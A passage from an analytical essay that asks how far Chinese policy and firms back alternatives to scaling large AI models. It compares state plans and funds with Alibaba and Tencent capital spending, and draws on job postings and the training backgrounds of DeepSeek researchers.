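All of the first ten items would help a company that trains a large model. Counting items is a crude way to weigh a policy, since one item can cost more than ten others, but the items also differ in how concrete they are. The summary names two public computing centres, a partnership with cloud companies and a shared system for managing the hardware, while for the new paths it lists only fields of research, with no facility or funding amount.

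The city's translators render the goal as "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". Yet items 12 to 17 are about using "AGI technologies" to answer residents' questions, guide patients, advise investors and help cars drive themselves. Officials cannot have meant these services to wait for a machine with human intelligence, so the term must cover the large models of 2023 in these items. The "new path" in item 11 may therefore mean only a new way to build useful systems.

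### A robot plan built on large models

In February 2025 the city of Beijing followed up part of item 11 with a plan for embodied AI in the years 2025 to 2027. The consultation draft, *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）*, came from the city's science and technology commission (北京市科学技术委员会). In it, officials call embodied AI, which is developed through robots, an important technical path to general AI.

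According to ijiwei, a Chinese technology news site, the final plan includes developing a large model as a robot's "brain" and improving a "cerebellum" model for its physical skills. The city also promised platforms for world-model simulation and data collection, and the draft set a goal of a dataset with about ten million entries. A robot that runs on a large model and learns from millions of recorded examples is an addition to scaling, and developers would improve it much as they improve a language model.

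By 2027 the city wants at least 50 core companies, 50 products in mass production, 100 large-scale uses and total output of more than 10,000 units. These targets suggest that it wants to build an industry, not only to insure against the failure of language models.

### Several paths in the AI+ opinions

The plainest official support for more than one research route is in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. In this August 2025 document, the State Council instructed ministries and provinces to "support multi-path technology exploration and underlying model architecture innovation". The document's next sentence is about more efficient ways to train and run models.

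Hannas and colleagues could fairly cite the first phrase as evidence that state policy favours several paths. But "multi-path" describes exploration of technology in general, and the drafters joined it to new model architectures. A team testing linear attention against sparse attention is also exploring several paths. The instruction applies equally to DeepSeek's work and Zeng Yi's, and a ministry could follow it without funding a replacement for large models.

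The sentence is in the seventh item of the document, after six fields in which the State Council wants people to use AI: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. New smart devices and AI agents are to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. The State Council later calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters, and for "patient capital", meaning investors who accept slow returns. Such investors could help a spiking-network laboratory or a chip factory.

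### The Five-Year Plan of March 2026

The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 ranks above all these documents and gives AI much more attention than the previous plan did. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six. The passages relevant to research routes are spread over two chapters. The table quotes them from EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, and groups them by their relation to scaling.

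| Passage | Where it stands | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| "high-performance AI chips" | Chapter 8, box on frontier science, under AI | Scaling |
| "feasibility studies" for ultra-large computing clusters | Chapter 12, on computing | Scaling |
| "more efficient model training and inference methods" | Chapter 12, on algorithms | Efficiency work |
| "exploration and innovation in model infrastructures" | Chapter 8, same box, under AI | Efficiency work, possibly a replacement |
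| Multimodal AI, agents, embodied and swarm intelligence | Chapter 12, on algorithms | Mostly additions |
| "exploring pathways towards general AI" | Chapter 12, same sentence | Any route |
| "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system" | Chapter 8, same box, under brain science | A replacement |
| New ways to fund "non-consensus projects" | Chapter 8, on strategic frontiers | Any unorthodox research |

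The odd English phrase "model infrastructures" probably means what the State Council's translator called "underlying model architecture". If so, the government is asking for new model designs, not data centres.

The clause on general AI is shorter and vaguer in Chinese than in translation. A LessWrong post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, quotes the original as 探索通用人工智能发展路径, literally "explore general AI development path". EUCLERA's translation has "actively exploring", but the Chinese has no word for "actively". Chinese nouns do not mark the plural, so the drafters may have meant one path or several. The post notes that the subject gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

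The brain-science line is the strongest official backing for a replacement, because it names a system to build. It is the last of five tasks, after working out how the brain functions, building tools to observe and regulate nerve cells, studying how to keep brains healthy, and treating brain diseases. Its place under brain science, apart from the AI entry, suggests that planners see the system as a product of neuroscience and do not expect AI companies to build it. The line includes no date, budget or definition of "general".

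"Non-consensus projects" are proposals that expert reviewers disagree about, so ordinary review tends to reject them. The government promises new ways of choosing and funding them. It also promises original and disruptive projects a larger share of support from the National Natural Science Foundation, the main funder of basic research. If most reviewers now favor large models, a team with a different approach to AI would benefit. But the promise on non-consensus projects covers all of science, so it applies equally to a chemist with an unpopular theory of batteries.

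The planners are more cautious about large clusters than one might expect, given that the government wants to scale. They commit to feasibility studies, which Paul Triolo, in the same forum, summarises as exploring the construction of such clusters. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks American export controls have pushed the planners to get more out of the hardware China already has. They want to pool computing power in a national network, stop local officials from building data centres that nobody needs, and move organisations to large public clouds. Small private data centres compete for the same scarce chips and use them less efficiently. By Schaefer's figures, about 28 per cent of Chinese organisations' computing is in the cloud, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States.

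The plan's AI+ programme also calls for robots with embodied AI to work where labour is short or conditions are dangerous. Triolo notes that the planners rank embodied intelligence with quantum technology, 6G and nuclear fusion among the industries of the future, which raises its standing specifically as an industry.

### Who chooses the route

Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, calls the plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics". Arcesati, an analyst at MERICS, makes a similar point in *China's next five-year bet on AI*. She reads the adoption targets of 70 and 90 per cent as signals to officials and firms about where the central government wants them to put their effort, and says the details are in sector and provincial plans.

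A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that a Five-Year Plan usually influences the criteria for promoting provincial leaders, and so commits resources in a way that the 2017 document did not. That is plausible for robot output or computing capacity, which a superior can check. It is harder to see how anyone would judge a provincial governor on exploring paths to general AI.

Under the plan, the government would give up much of its control over research routes, granting scientists "greater autonomy in determining technology pathways" and the lead companies on state projects similar freedom. According to Murphy, state universities and institutes produce a far greater share of research breakthroughs in China than in the United States, and the researchers responsible often have little contact with the firms that could use their work. The government therefore wants companies to take on more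 national research tasks and to have more influence over what the state pays for.

If the government carries this out, large models will probably benefit. Institute scientists such as Zeng would be freer to pursue brain-inspired AI, but more of the money would go to companies, and the leading AI companies have chosen scaling. That outcome is compatible with Wu Zhaohui's call to explore general AI by several routes, because in this system the variety comes from grant-holders making different choices.

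### What the state pays

None of these plans sets a budget for AI research, and few figures have been published elsewhere. The clearest comes from Beijing. According to ijiwei, an official said at the press conference for the robot plan that the city had set up a 15-year investment fund of 100 billion yuan, mainly for AI, robots and other industries of the future. Spread evenly, that is about 6.7 billion yuan a year. An investment fund buys stakes in companies and is meant to recover its money, so it suits a robot maker with orders better than a laboratory that simulates the prefrontal cortex.

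The state set up a national AI industry fund in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, nearly all of it from its semiconductor fund. In 2021 the science ministry set aside about 3.1 billion yuan for the Brain Science and Brain-Inspired Research project, part of a long-term programme called Science and Technology Innovation 2030. Only some of this was for AI, since the project also covers brain diseases, cognition and the development of children's brains. The same programme has a separate project for AI.

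Neither in its 2023 measures nor in its robot plan does the city give an amount for BAAI or BIGAI.

Much larger sums go to chips. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report, published before the Five-Year Plan came out, that the government was planning up to 500 billion yuan of additional subsidies for semiconductor companies. If that is right, the chip subsidies would be up to five times the size of Beijing's fund. They would also help makers of cars and phones, but Arcesati expects the AI chip designers Huawei and Cambricon to take as much support as they can get. Public money also reaches the model companies directly, as when state-led funds invested in Zhipu. The state therefore supports scaling as well as the alternatives to it.

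Money also reaches technology firms through bank loans. According to Triolo, loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and some large banks were aiming to raise their lending to innovative companies by about 30 per cent. These loans go to every kind of technology, so the total does not show how much reaches AI or any one branch of it.

### What Alibaba and Tencent pay

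Capital spending, the money a company puts into long-lasting assets such as buildings and computers, is easier to follow because listed companies have to report it. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan between July and September 2026, up 60 per cent from 31.5 billion a year earlier, according to the finance site Eastmoney (东方财富网, *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元*, 2026). It had spent 67.8 billion in the previous quarter. Rao (饶, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, 2026) puts the total for the two quarters at over 118 billion yuan. That is nearly a third of the 380 billion that Alibaba promised in early 2025 to spend over three years.

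Not all of the growth in spending went toward extra computing power. Alibaba attributes the increase partly to higher prices for chip components, the uneven timing of purchases, and general-purpose processors, which AI agents need in larger numbers.

Tencent's capital spending was even higher, at 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter. That was up 54.3 per cent on the previous quarter, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026), which implies about 52.8 billion between April and June. The third-quarter total was 39 per cent of the company's revenue and more than its net profit of 63.6 billion. It covers land, office campuses and intellectual property as well as computers and data centres, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026).

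Tencent also pays for computing power in advance. Its free cash flow for the quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan. The Standard reports that it would have been plus 16.9 billion without these prepayments, so they came to about 86 billion. Tencent counts them in its operating cash flow, which suggests they are separate from capital spending. But an executive on the earnings call seems to have treated prepayments and cash capital spending as the same thing, so adding the two could count some money twice.

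Tencent says the prepayments support its Hy family of models, the running of its office agent WorkBuddy, and outside demand for its cloud. Its president, Martin Lau, said the infrastructure is mainly for new AI businesses and can later train successive generations of models, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

Alibaba now reports its model laboratory together with its Qwen consumer and office products. This unit took in 4.4 billion yuan in the third quarter and lost 10.5 billion, up from a loss of 3.4 billion a year earlier. Alibaba attributes the larger loss to more investment in AI and the rising cost of answering users of the Qwen app. The quarterly loss was about one and a half times what Beijing's fund would spend in a year at an even pace.

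ByteDance, probably the biggest spender of all, is a private company and does not publish accounts of this kind.

The start-up labs are smaller, but their research budgets follow the same pattern. According to its listing document, Z.ai spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research in 2024, seven times its revenue, and about 70 per cent of that went on computing services. MiniMax reported spending about $189 million on research that year, six times its revenue.

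### The ratio

The table gives each sum in billions of yuan over six months. The figures for Alibaba and Tencent are their spending from April to September 2026. The figures for public programmes are based on even spending over the stated number of years, which is an assumed ten years for the national fund and an assumed five for the brain project.

| Source of money | Basis | Six months (billion yuan) |
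|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Capital spending | 134.2 |
| Alibaba | Capital spending | 118.2 |
| Z.ai | Research spending, half of the 2024 total | 1.1 |
| Beijing's investment fund | 100 billion over 15 years | 3.3 |
| National AI industry fund | 60 billion over ten years | 3.0 |
| Brain science project | 3.1 billion over five years | 0.3 |

Alibaba and Tencent together spent about 252 billion yuan in six months, two and a half times what Beijing's fund is meant to invest over its lifetime. That is about 76 times the fund's share for the same six months.

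This comparison counts every yuan in the fund as money for alternatives, which greatly overstates their share, because the fund backs AI companies of any kind. It also counts all capital spending as money for scaling, though much of it pays for cloud services that Alibaba and Tencent sell to other firms, and some of it for offices. If only a tenth of the capital spending went into developing models and a third of the fund went to embodied and brain-inspired work, the ratio would be about 23 to 1.

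Other assumptions would raise or lower the ratio. Funds often invest most of their money early, and if Beijing's fund spent everything in its first five years, the ratio would drop from 76 to 25. Adding the national fund and the brain project, and again counting all of the money as support for alternatives, gives a ratio of about 38. Including ByteDance would raise all these ratios.

The public spending figure may also omit something large. According to the Five-Year Plan, China spends 2.8 per cent of its GDP on all research and development, and GDP has passed 140 trillion yuan, so the total is about 3.9 trillion yuan a year. A brain-inspired AI programme of 10 billion yuan a year would be a quarter of one per cent of that, and could easily be spread over university budgets and institute grants that no one adds up. Such a programme would lower the ratio of 76 to about 30. Outsiders cannot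 rule it out, because few Chinese programmes publish a breakdown by research direction.

The ratio of spending is also a poor measure of how seriously China takes each approach, because the approaches do not cost the same. China could take alternatives to scaling seriously and still spend thirty times as much on data centres. Scaling is expensive by definition, while Zeng's simulations of brain areas need researchers and modest computers. If the state multiplied their budget by a hundred, it might have trouble finding people to hire. Liang Wenfeng also told investors that exploring continual learning takes ideas and very few chips.

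Hannas and colleagues claim that China directs "significant resources" at alternatives to scaling, but the published sums for brain-inspired AI do not resemble the mass investment in the solar campaign they cite as a precedent. Beijing does want to build robots in quantity, but these will mostly run on large models.

### Against American spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026, according to Brookings, or $325 billion per half year. Alibaba and Tencent together spent roughly $38 billion in six months, at the rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar used in Alibaba's accounts. The American half-year total is nearly nine times as large, and the average per company is a little over four times as large. The comparison is rough because the American figure is a plan for the full year, while the Chinese figure is actual spending.

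Spending on this scale by American companies complicates the argument about a Western monoculture. Even if the two governments spent the same on brain-inspired and embodied research, the American mix would look several times more lopsided because American companies can buy more chips. China's portfolio could therefore look more balanced without China doing more work on alternatives. Showing that China does more would require comparing spending on alternatives directly, including American grants such as those that supported Zhu Songchun at UCLA, but the Chinese figures are not public.

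### What the companies do when they cannot buy chips

Tencent told investors that its capital spending would stay near its peak through 2027 and then decline. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects the company to spend most heavily in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and wants it to generate cash again in the second half of 2028. In August, Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of new shares to pay for AI, mostly infrastructure. In September, it announced plans for more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*.

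By November Wu was less sure, telling analysts that new controls on computing exports had changed the outlook and that, on a first assessment, Alibaba might lower its long-term target for computing power and its overall investment. He kept the cloud division's goal of $100 billion in external revenue by 2030, Rao reports. Tencent said the chip limits would make its next Hunyuan model take longer to train, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*.

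Tencent and Alibaba both have the money for more advanced chips than they can get. On these calls, their executives described continuing the same programme more slowly, whereas a company that saw scaling as one bet among several might shift some of the budget to research that needs less hardware. Tencent is looking at partners in other regions for the most advanced processors, and at domestic chips, which it says can already handle the computing behind its cloud revenue. Alibaba is counting on its chip unit, T-Head, which plans to release a new processor in early 2027 and increase supply through 2028.

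## Who works in the leading model groups and what they are hired to do

Job advertisements and the author lists of technical papers are better guides to what a company's researchers spend their time on than its accounts, which give the price of its chips.

### Job postings at six firms

In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, written for Epoch AI, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) reviewed the openings on six Chinese firms' careers sites on 23 June. They reasoned that a firm's job advertisements contain clues to its plans because they have to describe the skills it needs. The table lists the areas of work in which they found openings.

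| Area | DeepSeek | Moonshot | MiniMax | Z.ai | ByteDance (Seed) | Alibaba (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and coding agents | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Role-play and companions | Yes | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robotics and embodied AI | None | None | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI for science | None | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cars | None | None | None | None | None | Yes |
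| Generating images and video | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voice and speech | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware and wearables | None | None | None | None | Yes | Yes |

Wu and colleagues conclude that start-ups concentrate on language models and products that run on them, while platform companies invest in a wider range of projects. A typical DeepSeek job advertisement is for an engineer to work on an "agent harness", the software through which a model uses tools. Alibaba's Qwen team wants someone to develop a voice assistant for cars. Wu and colleagues think the difference arises because platform companies already have a foothold in the supply chains for physical goods and can afford the loss if a large investment fails.

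Z.ai doesn't fit either description neatly. It mostly hires for language models, but it had two robotics openings in X-Lab, a new unit for exploring research frontiers such as new model architectures. X-Lab is the study's closest example of a start-up hiring for a different route to general AI. But its route may not be very different, because its work on architectures could mean looking for the next form of sparse attention, and Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, wants memory and continual learning for large models.

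The jobs in the table differ mainly in the products they involve. Companions, cars and wearable devices can all run on a large pretrained model. The robotics jobs probably belong in the same group, since ByteDance's robot controller, GR-3, has one of Alibaba's Qwen models at its core. Wu and colleagues' table has no row for brain-inspired AI or for learning from small data, so it doesn't show whether any of the six firms was hiring for either.

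Other openings concern the supply of computing power. DeepSeek advertised for someone to work at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and MiniMax for people to help build its own data centres. Moonshot wanted staff to buy cloud computing and data-centre capacity and manage the two together. ByteDance wanted one engineer to make its models run faster on Nvidia chips and another with experience of Huawei's Ascend chips or Cambricon's. Start-ups would have little reason to build their own data centres if they expected to need less computing power.

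Job postings are an uneven guide to firms' research priorities. The table marks a firm "Yes" in a field whether it has one opening or a hundred, which favours large employers. DeepSeek had only 47 of the 1,604 postings, about 3 per cent, and a firm with hundreds is much more likely to have at least one in any given field. The snapshot was also taken two days before DeepSeek announced its plan to double every department. Postings show only vacancies, so a firm that already has the robotics staff it wants has no reason to advertise for more.

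A gap in the table does not necessarily mean that a company does no work in that area. MiniMax had no openings in coding, yet it designed its M2 model for coding and agents, so its lack of robotics openings is weak evidence that it does no work on robots. The evidence is better for DeepSeek, because Liang Wenfeng has told investors that robots can wait.

The study leaves out all the state-backed institutes and Tencent, which has invested heavily in world models. It also has no matching table for American laboratories, so it can't show that Chinese firms spread their research more widely than American ones do.

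### Students on the core teams

Wu and colleagues compared job postings from the six Chinese firms with those from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The American laboratories asked for a minimum of 5.5 years' experience on average, and the Chinese firms asked for 1.6. Part of the gap arises because they counted campus recruitment as requiring no experience. Among only the postings that state a figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years and the American average was still 5.5.

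The firms hire recent graduates partly because the Chinese government presses universities to find their graduates work through campus recruitment. Nearly a fifth of the engineering openings at the six firms were campus jobs. ByteDance has a scheme called Top Seed for current students and recent graduates.

Several Western writers and engineers toured the labs in late April 2026 and found the staff as young as the advertisements suggest. Nathan Lambert, who works on language models at the American institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that a large proportion of the core contributors at all the labs are students. He says that OpenAI and Anthropic offer no internships, and that interns at Google worry the company will keep them away from important work. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected (2026), found that most of the interns he met were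 doctoral students on placements of one or two years. The labs give them the same access to data, computing power and internal systems as permanent employees.

Matt White, a technology chief at the Linux Foundation, puts the average age of the researchers he met at about 25 in *Eight Days in China*, and reports that one lab had high school students on its team. He travelled with Lambert, whom Xu also names as a companion, so the three accounts draw on many of the same meetings.

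The labs gave Xu two reasons for hiring students. First, they don't see professors or experienced industry researchers as a good source of talent, because language models are too new and change too fast for a track record to count for much. Second, universities have too little computing power for doctoral students to test their ideas, so supervisors send them to a lab, which lets them publish jointly with the university. Moonshot and Tsinghua have produced papers together in this way.

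DeepSeek employs about 300 people, fewer than ten of them on the business side, according to White. Its V4 report lists nearly 300 research and engineering authors and marks ten as having left, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026). ByteDance's Seed group is noticeably larger and more specialised than most of the labs White visited.

Many of DeepSeek's authors do work that has little to do with new ideas. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that the V3 report credits 148 people with research and engineering, 30 with data annotation and 17 with business and compliance. About one in seven therefore labelled data, and Liang later told investors that half his core researchers were doing so.

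### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Zegart and Johnston looked up the 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a free catalogue that links researchers to their publications and institutions. In June 2026 they extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors for the Hoover Institution. Of the 271 whose institutions they could trace, 145, or 53.5 per cent, had worked and studied only at Chinese ones, compared with 55.2 per cent a year earlier. In the 2025 study, 49 authors had some connection with an American institution, and for 31 of them it had lasted a single year.

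These figures contain obvious errors. The American institutions in the 2025 list include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Pfizer and a cancer centre in Texas. Zhenda Xie, one of the 31 people who worked on all five papers, appears there with eight years at UCLA and Optica, a society for optics researchers. That looks like the career of a physicist with the same name. Liang Wenfeng is listed as having moved back and forth between China and the United States, although he made his career at a Chinese hedge fund.

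*Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) describes how common names and different spellings make it hard to tell researchers apart. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* warns researchers that their profiles may include someone else's work.

Such mistakes wrongly assign foreign careers to people who never left China, so the true share of researchers trained in China is probably higher than 53.5 per cent. The opposite error is also possible, because someone who took a foreign degree without publishing there would count as trained in China. The 85 authors with no traceable institution probably include many of the youngest. On balance, most of DeepSeek's researchers seem to have trained entirely in China, which matches Xu's impression of the interns.

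Zegart and Johnston also dispute that DeepSeek's staff are inexperienced. The median author in their first study had 249 citations, not far below the 338 for OpenAI's o1 contributors, and had published more. But the citations were counted in February 2025, so they include references to DeepSeek's own papers. By 2026 the median had risen to 681, and the Hoover Institution's update attributes part of the increase to how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's results. Merged author profiles also inflate the numbers. The average author had 61 publications, which is a lot for people mostly in their twenties, while the median had 24. Citations show that these researchers' work is influential, but they are a poor measure of research experience.

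### Movement between China and the United States

According to the Hoover Institution's update, 70.3 per cent of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China. Zegart and Johnston see this as a problem for American universities, which train researchers who then leave. The sample can't establish that, because it includes only people who worked on DeepSeek papers and so leaves out Chinese researchers who stayed in America to work for Google or OpenAI.

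In the Carnegie Endowment study *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed 100 Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and had a paper accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had returned to China, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Sheehan called the result "honestly quite surprising".

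This sample has the opposite bias because it consists of people who were already established in the United States. White thinks the change is happening among younger people. He reports that Chinese students with advanced degrees from universities such as Stanford and Berkeley no longer join American labs by default, and that many of the strongest students now never apply to go abroad. He formed this impression in Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, where he was bound to meet people who had gone home or never left. The two studies and White's account would all be right if most established researchers stay in America while China trains more and more newcomers itself.

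Qian says senior researchers are hard to bring back because Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs do and have fewer chips, which gives researchers less freedom to try new ideas. Chinese labs may therefore hire young staff partly out of necessity. A lab that can't match American salaries or hardware can still recruit a doctoral student whose university has even less computing power.

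The best-known returnees went to large-model groups. Yang Zhilin worked at Meta and Google Brain before he founded Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. Zhu Songchun, however, returned from UCLA to pursue a different approach to AI at a new state-backed institute.

### Whether the advocates of alternatives work in the model groups

If the leading firms were hedging against the failure of large models, their model-building groups should include some of the scientists who propose replacements, or those scientists' close colleagues. Zegart and Johnston name the 31 people who worked on all of DeepSeek's first five papers. The list includes none of the six scientists Hannas and colleagues mainly rely on to argue that China spreads its research: Zhu, Zeng Yi, Tang Jie, Huang Tiejun, Xu Bo and Zhang Yaqin. Pu Muming is also absent, as is Peng Yujia, who led the paper on the Tong Test.

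That is a weak test on its own, because the director of an institute rarely writes code for a company. Former students would be a better sign, but the evidence about them is less clear. In the 2025 study, 53 of DeepSeek's authors had some link with the Chinese Academy of Sciences or one of the 153 institutions under it, more than with any university. Zeng's laboratory belongs to one of these, CASIA. But the academy covers every branch of science, and Zegart and Johnston don't separate its AI institutes from the others. CASIA also has its own large pretrained model, Zidong Taichu, so a young engineer could have trained there without working on spiking neurons.

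The start-ups' origins also have little to do with the replacement programmes. Z.ai came out of Tang's large-model work at Tsinghua in 2019. Moonshot's Yang studied at Tsinghua and wrote a paper with Tang on controlling a model's output. MiniMax's founders were computer vision researchers at the Chinese company SenseTime, according to White. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, and some of its staff started at the fund.

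Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, adds that dozens of Chinese companies maintain their own model families, including the food delivery company Meituan and the electronics maker Xiaomi. Gul thinks this protects China because no single failure would remove it from the frontier, and because different firms may come to lead in different skills. Having many firms does protect China if one company collapses, but it would not help much if large models themselves reached a limit, since nearly all these firms are building the same kind of system. Staff can also carry methods from one firm to the next. Luo Fuli, one of the 31, now leads the development of Xiaomi's models.

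CSET's researchers cite Tang among the sceptics of scaling, yet his company's models are among the largest in China. His moves so far, from knowledge graphs to large models and then to WuDao 2.0, have all been towards scaling. X-Lab may be a move in another direction, but it was still small, with two robotics openings.

Zhang Yaqin also has a connection, through Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), which he heads. White reports that AIR and ByteDance's Seed group jointly developed DAPO, a reinforcement learning method for language models, and released it for anyone to use. Zhang would see no inconsistency in his institute helping to improve the models he criticises, since he wants to build on large models.

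Zhu and Zeng, the two who clearly want to do without a large pretrained model, have no such visible ties to the leading groups. Where replacement research and the model companies are connected, the institutes have borrowed from the companies, as CASIA did when it built its spiking language models from Alibaba's Qwen. Lambert, who spoke to most of the leading labs, saw no sign that senior officials influenced any technical decision about the models. So although the state supports brain-inspired AI, it doesn't seem to instruct these groups to work on it.

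### What a young staff can try

Liang says DeepSeek hires for ability rather than experience, and the labs similarly told Xu that they want fresh minds who think from first principles. Some labs told him that looking for ideas at academic conferences was now a waste of time, because the papers are out of date by the time they appear.

Lambert thinks students are good at building language models because they are used to absorbing a great deal quickly and dropping their assumptions about what works. People in the field have had to do this repeatedly over the past few years, as it moved from scaling mixtures of experts to scaling reinforcement learning and then to agents. Lambert thinks students are also more willing to do dull work, and to see their own idea left out if the model is better without it. Lambert has heard of American labs paying off a senior researcher to stop complaints about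 an idea that didn't make it into the final model.

These are advantages for improving large models. Both of the shifts Lambert describes took place within the large-model method. A researcher who was 25 in 2026 was about 21 when ChatGPT came out, and few people of that age can have spent long on any other approach. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, by contrast, has studied embodied AI since the 1980s. Young researchers may be more open than older ones to a new attention method or optimiser, but less likely to propose a system that uses neither.

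Lambert describes the labs as ideal "fast-followers", good at solving problems that others have shown can be solved. This matches Yao Shunyu's complaint that Chinese researchers prefer safe problems. Leaders at the more academic labs told Lambert that they want to encourage research that opens new fields. Some technical leaders doubted that this would happen soon, because it would require China to redesign its education and its incentives for scientists. The new forms of attention and residual connections from DeepSeek and Moonshot are arguably more than imitation, and other labs have copied them, but they are inventions within a known method, which is where a fast follower would be expected to invent.

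How much a researcher can try depends on computing power as well as temperament. Some labs told Xu that they divide their chips in a ratio of 3:1:1 between research, pretraining and post-training, and others said research took about half. Lin Junyang of Alibaba had said in January that serving customers took most of the company's computing power. The 3:1:1 ratio leaves no share for customers, so it may cover only the chips used to develop models. A platform company such as Alibaba also has far more users to serve than most start-ups.

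Even 60 per cent of a small supply of chips is not much. When the visitors told one group of researchers roughly how many chips OpenAI has for each researcher, "their jaws literally dropped", Xu writes. He thinks the labs are sensible to use so much of their computing power on experiments, because they have the chips for only a few large training runs and each has to succeed. Small experiments suit minor improvements that are visible in a small model, but not ideas whose strengths or faults appear only at full size, as MiniMax found with linear attention. An untried route to general AI would be harder still to judge this way.

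The mood among staff may be less harmonious than the visitors found it, since labs are likely to show foreign guests a favorable picture. A reader who works at one of the labs told Lambert that rivalry between Chinese labs is real, and that people may have hidden it from him because he was a guest. The same reader doubted that a strong engineering culture would be enough to build superintelligence, and thought it would also take people who can think about society, politics and morality.

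The staff's age may matter less than who makes the decisions. White describes DeepSeek as a place where no idea is considered bad, but also as a "very much top-down organization" in which Liang has the last word. Liang sees no limit to scaling and regards world models as irrelevant to higher intelligence. A young researcher at DeepSeek with a radical idea would have to persuade him first, which would be easier if the idea were for a better language model.
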